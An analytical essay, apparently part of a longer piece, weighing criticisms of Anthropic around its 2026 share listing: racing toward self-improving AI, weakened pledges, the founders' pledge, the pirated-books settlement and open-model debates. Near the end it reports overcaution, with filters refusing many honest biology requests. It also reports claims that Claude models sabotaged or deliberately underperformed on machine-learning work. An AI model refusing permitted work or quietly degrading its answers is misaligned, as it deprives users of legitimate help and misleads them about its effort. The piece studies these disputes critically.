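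No company can fully answer the legitimacy objection by behaving well. It can weaken the objection by giving outsiders powers it cannot take back. However, Anthropic can end its arrangement with the embedded evaluators, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can act only through directors.

### Promises under commercial pressure

Even if the right people were in charge, they would still have competitors and investors, and a developer that can revise its own promises is most likely to do so when keeping them would hurt its business. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026), Amodei himself warned in his January essay that the AI race was so competitive that no organisation could be trusted to slow down, even when the risks were severe. Four weeks later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, mainly because of its rivals.

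Anthropic warned investors about the same pressure in its October share filing. It said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This could lead to accidents, action by regulators and damage to its reputation, and "could adversely affect our business" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic also told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

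Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in SpaceX's. Companies write these sections partly to protect themselves, because shareholders who lose money cannot easily sue over a danger that the company disclosed. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic feels responsible, and better evidence of what its lawyers thought might happen.

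The filing's passages on competition are more worrying. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and he found no sign in it that the company would slow down alone. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that it cannot do without the activity it considers most dangerous. A compromise such as a later release is harder here than in most conflicts between safety and profit, because a rival could close the loop first while Anthropic held back.

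Anthropic has some good answers. It doesn't need money immediately, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, nearly twice what it has promised to pay suppliers in the year from September. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so even halting all sales for six weeks would have cost it less than $8 billion. The founders' votes also protect them from impatient shareholders. And a month after the filing, Anthropic did slow down alone by postponing its next training run.

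McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the stock market to test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. The company passed an early test with the November delay, but its shares were rising at the time. A bad quarter in which a rival took its customers would be a harder test.

#### The founders' pledge

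Amodei and his six co-founders have also promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. IBTimes UK reports that staff have pledged shares too, and that the company matches their donations. These pledges partly counter the suspicion that the founders are motivated by money.

If releasing a model early raised the share price by 10 per cent, a founder with $20 billion of stock, roughly what each held at the offer price, would gain $2 billion. Under the pledge, the founder would keep $400 million of that and give away $1.6 billion. This cuts the selfish reason to hurry by four-fifths, though $400 million would still tempt most people. But it also gives a generous founder a new reason to hurry, because $1.6 billion could pay for a great many vaccines. For the pledge to encourage caution, the founder would have to be indifferent to how much good the money could do.

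IBTimes UK describes such giving as a kind of insurance for people whose technology may cause unrest, and doubts that money could fully make up for lost livelihoods or weakened democratic norms. The donors also choose the causes, so the people who lose their jobs have no claim on the money.

Greed was probably never the most dangerous incentive. A founder who wanted no money could still fear losing to Altman, and would fear it more the more firmly he believed that his own company was the safest. The pledge does not address that fear.

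### Warning of a danger and racing towards it

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of hurrying to be the first with self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such AI or that a few people might use it to gain too much power. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it.

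*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and wants self-improving AI stopped, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Distrust of one company among so many different people is worth taking seriously, but they could not have agreed on what it should do instead.

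In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning the public of extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". The institute points out that Claude now writes over 90 per cent of its own code. It also cites a leaked pitch to investors from 2023, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The pitch is weaker evidence than it looks, because TechCrunch, which published the phrase, took it to refer to constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic had already described openly.

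Anthropic does not contradict itself by building a technology it calls dangerous if it believes that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. Whether that belief justifies its part in speeding up the race is a separate dispute. The better complaint is that the company's leaders describe the danger differently to different audiences. Nate Soares, posting as So8res, objects that Amodei changed the subject when Cooper asked him on television in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has written that he does believe this, and he puts the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade.

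#### Coxon's resignation

Hubinger was just as blunt when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon announced his departure on X on 8 September, warning about unsafe development and about people underestimating what AI can do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

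Coxon gave up his shares to leave Anthropic ten weeks before a stock market listing that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Few critics have given up as much to speak out, so it is hard to accuse him of seeking advantage. Within days Joe Benton, who had managed a team there that studied how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, called for more openness and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, 2026). Nolan reports that on the day the shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on self-improving AI.

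Anthropic deserves credit for letting Hubinger, a senior employee, publicly agree with a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Most companies would not have allowed it. His candour makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding the danger. But he also admitted that the company is going ahead without a plan, which supports the charge that it is reckless.

#### Calvin's complaints and Amodei's reply

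Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the most detailed case in October. The dispute began when somebody leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden much state AI law, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill. On 19 October Calvin complained that Anthropic's answer to its critics still avoided the main issue. Amodei replied at length two days later, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. His answers to Calvin's nine complaints fall into three groups.

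| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing, lets Claude lead 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business and began before he called for a slower pace |
| It dropped its promise to pause, and wrote a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally | It needed the flexibility |
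| It told Congress that a misconfiguration explained Claude's hacking of outsiders, remarked that "you can't do safety from second place", and drafted the bill | It could have handled these better, and he takes responsibility |

Amodei then listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that cost it money and made AI safer:

- helping to pass SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular;
- putting strict biological filters on its models;
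- holding back Mythos;
- calling for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*;
- refusing the Pentagon's terms;
- supporting export controls on chips;
- refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control;
- publishing long safety reports;
- putting 5 per cent of its stock into the Public Benefit Fund.

He said Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

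Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so an ordinary company might support such controls. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled the company to make them in several cases. The Mythos delay and the refusal of Chinese customers are harder to explain by self-interest.

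Expensive sacrifices for safety do not answer Calvin's question, because a company can make them and still be racing. Amodei did not deny the complaints about racing, which he called ordinary business. He argued that the race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier, which makes racing part of the plan. That position is consistent, but it leaves Anthropic doing quickly what he wrote in September "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The November delays bring the company's conduct closer to his words, but they amount to only weeks.

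### Harms that are already here

Some critics object to the argument about extinction itself, because a company that worries about saving humanity can overlook the people it is harming. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential critique of large language models, made this case in March 2023. They were replying to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that talk of an imagined apocalypse distracts people from what companies are doing now: exploiting workers, taking other people's data, producing a flood of synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands.

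The objection that worry about catastrophe crowds out attention to everyday harms only partly applies to Daniela Amodei's definition of radical responsibility, because her list of harms included child safety and user wellness. Outside grades also support her to some extent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index rated Anthropic higher on current harms than on existential safety, so their grades show no sign of this crowding out.

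Anthropic's most formal rules cover only catastrophes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to harm himself. The company may handle that case well, but no comparable document commits it to a level of safety for children or requires it to publish a Risk Report about them. OpenAI's framework also covers only severe harms. Florida now alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while suppressing internal safety warnings. OpenAI has replied that its protections lead the industry.

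#### Workers

Dario Amodei has done as much as anyone to draw attention to AI's effect on workers. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and his January essay treats economic disruption as one of the main dangers. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic's IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), four policy experts raise questions that these warnings do not answer: who gains from the sale of shares, who bears the risks, and how the public could share in the wealth.

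It would also not make much sense for a company to hold back a model because it was too useful to employers. Cheaper legal advice or medical care helps people even if it displaces some of those who provide it, and governments have better tools for sharing the gains, such as taxes and unemployment insurance. This part of the objection therefore points more to the limits of what any developer can prevent than to neglect by Anthropic.

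#### Authors

The objection is strongest when it concerns authors. In June 2025 the federal judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, starting in 2021, the year it was founded. He ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which American law allows without the writer's permission, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirate sites. Anthropic later bought printed books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup found this lawful.

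Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion over roughly 480,000 books, about $3,000 for each. The Rio Times reported that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a jury could in theory have awarded anything from about $360 million to $72 billion. Experts think a loss in court could have crippled or ended the company, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*. The settlement equalled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but about eight days of its revenue a year later.

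Many companies that don't worry about catastrophe have also copied books, so that worry did not cause the copying. But the case shows a gap in the definition of radical responsibility, which covers harms that the finished technology might do. The writers were harmed while Anthropic was still making the technology. Anthropic needed no special foresight to know that people own the copyright in their books, and its later purchases show that there was another way. The writers got their money because they sued, not because the company had considered their interests in advance.

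### Too much caution?

Like Verdon, the signatory Thomas Wolf would like to see AI spread faster. He co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had voiced their side's complaint in June 2025, when he said that Amodei thinks AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang also said that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open. Amodei denied saying anything like what Huang had attributed to him and called the claim the most outrageous lie he had heard.

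#### Exaggerating the danger

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) records a long-standing accusation that companies engage in "doom marketing", advertising their products by calling them too powerful. The timing of such warnings can look bad. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic asked AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

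Yet Dario Amodei and Chris Olah wrote about accidents from badly designed AI in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, five years before they had a company to promote. Coxon issued the same warning while giving up his shares. The founders are very unlikely to have invented their fears to sell Claude, but they could still be wrong, and even an honest company has an incentive to believe that its product is extraordinary. Tests by outsiders, like the British institute's simulated network attack, are a better guide to whether a company's claims are right than the sincerity of the people making them.

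#### Open models

When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude for cyber espionage, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. This charge goes beyond the usual complaint about regulatory capture because it could apply even to a rule that treats every company alike.

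A law could let officials block any model that would help someone make a biological weapon. A closed model could pass with filters that its developer controls, but an open model with the same abilities would fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the filters. The law would therefore end the release of open models at that level of ability, even without mentioning them. Researchers who now examine the weights, and hospitals that want to keep patients' records on their own computers, would depend on a few suppliers.

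Anthropic's side can answer that the rule treats the two models differently because nobody can recall published weights after discovering that they help people make weapons. The case is convincing for the most dangerous biological abilities but less clear for cyber attacks, because defenders need the same abilities and a developer in another country may publish an equivalent model anyway. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would take 6 to 12 months to catch up with Mythos, but by October it was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Restrictions at American companies allow some time for repairs, but it may be less than the companies expect.

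#### Withholding useful tools

Ordinary users complain that Claude will not help them. Amodei acknowledged in his reply to Calvin that biologists joke about Anthropic's filters and that rivals use the filters to sell their own models. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 comes from a would-be attacker, and that a filter catches 99 per cent of attackers but wrongly stops 1 per cent of everyone else. The filter would then block about 1,000 honest people for each attacker it caught. That may well be justified if the attacker could start an epidemic, but it would be absurd if he could only deface a website. Anthropic knows roughly how many honest requests it refuses, but the biologists it refuses do not get to decide how many are too many.

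In late November the complaints turned to AI research. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, reports that Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic on contract, accused Claude models of trying to sabotage machine-learning work at every stage. He grew so fed up that he built a tool to hand the work to other companies' models. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company does not weaken answers about AI research when users ask for them. But he added that with Claude Fable 5.2 "we limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work". (Kernels are small programs that make AI chips calculate efficiently.)

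Schirano's word "sabotage" implies intent in each conversation, which one annoyed user's experience cannot establish. The limit that Arbus confirmed is less serious, and people who fear self-improving AI should welcome it. But a user whose request is refused knows it and can go elsewhere, while one who gets a poor answer because the developer left out a skill may waste a week before he suspects the cause. A plain notice in the product would be an easy fix.

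A limit on AI research skills also handicaps Anthropic's competitors, so the suspicion about motive would remain. The limit slows everyone's research except Anthropic's if its own researchers use a version without it. If they work under the same limit, Anthropic gives up some of the speed that it told investors it needs.
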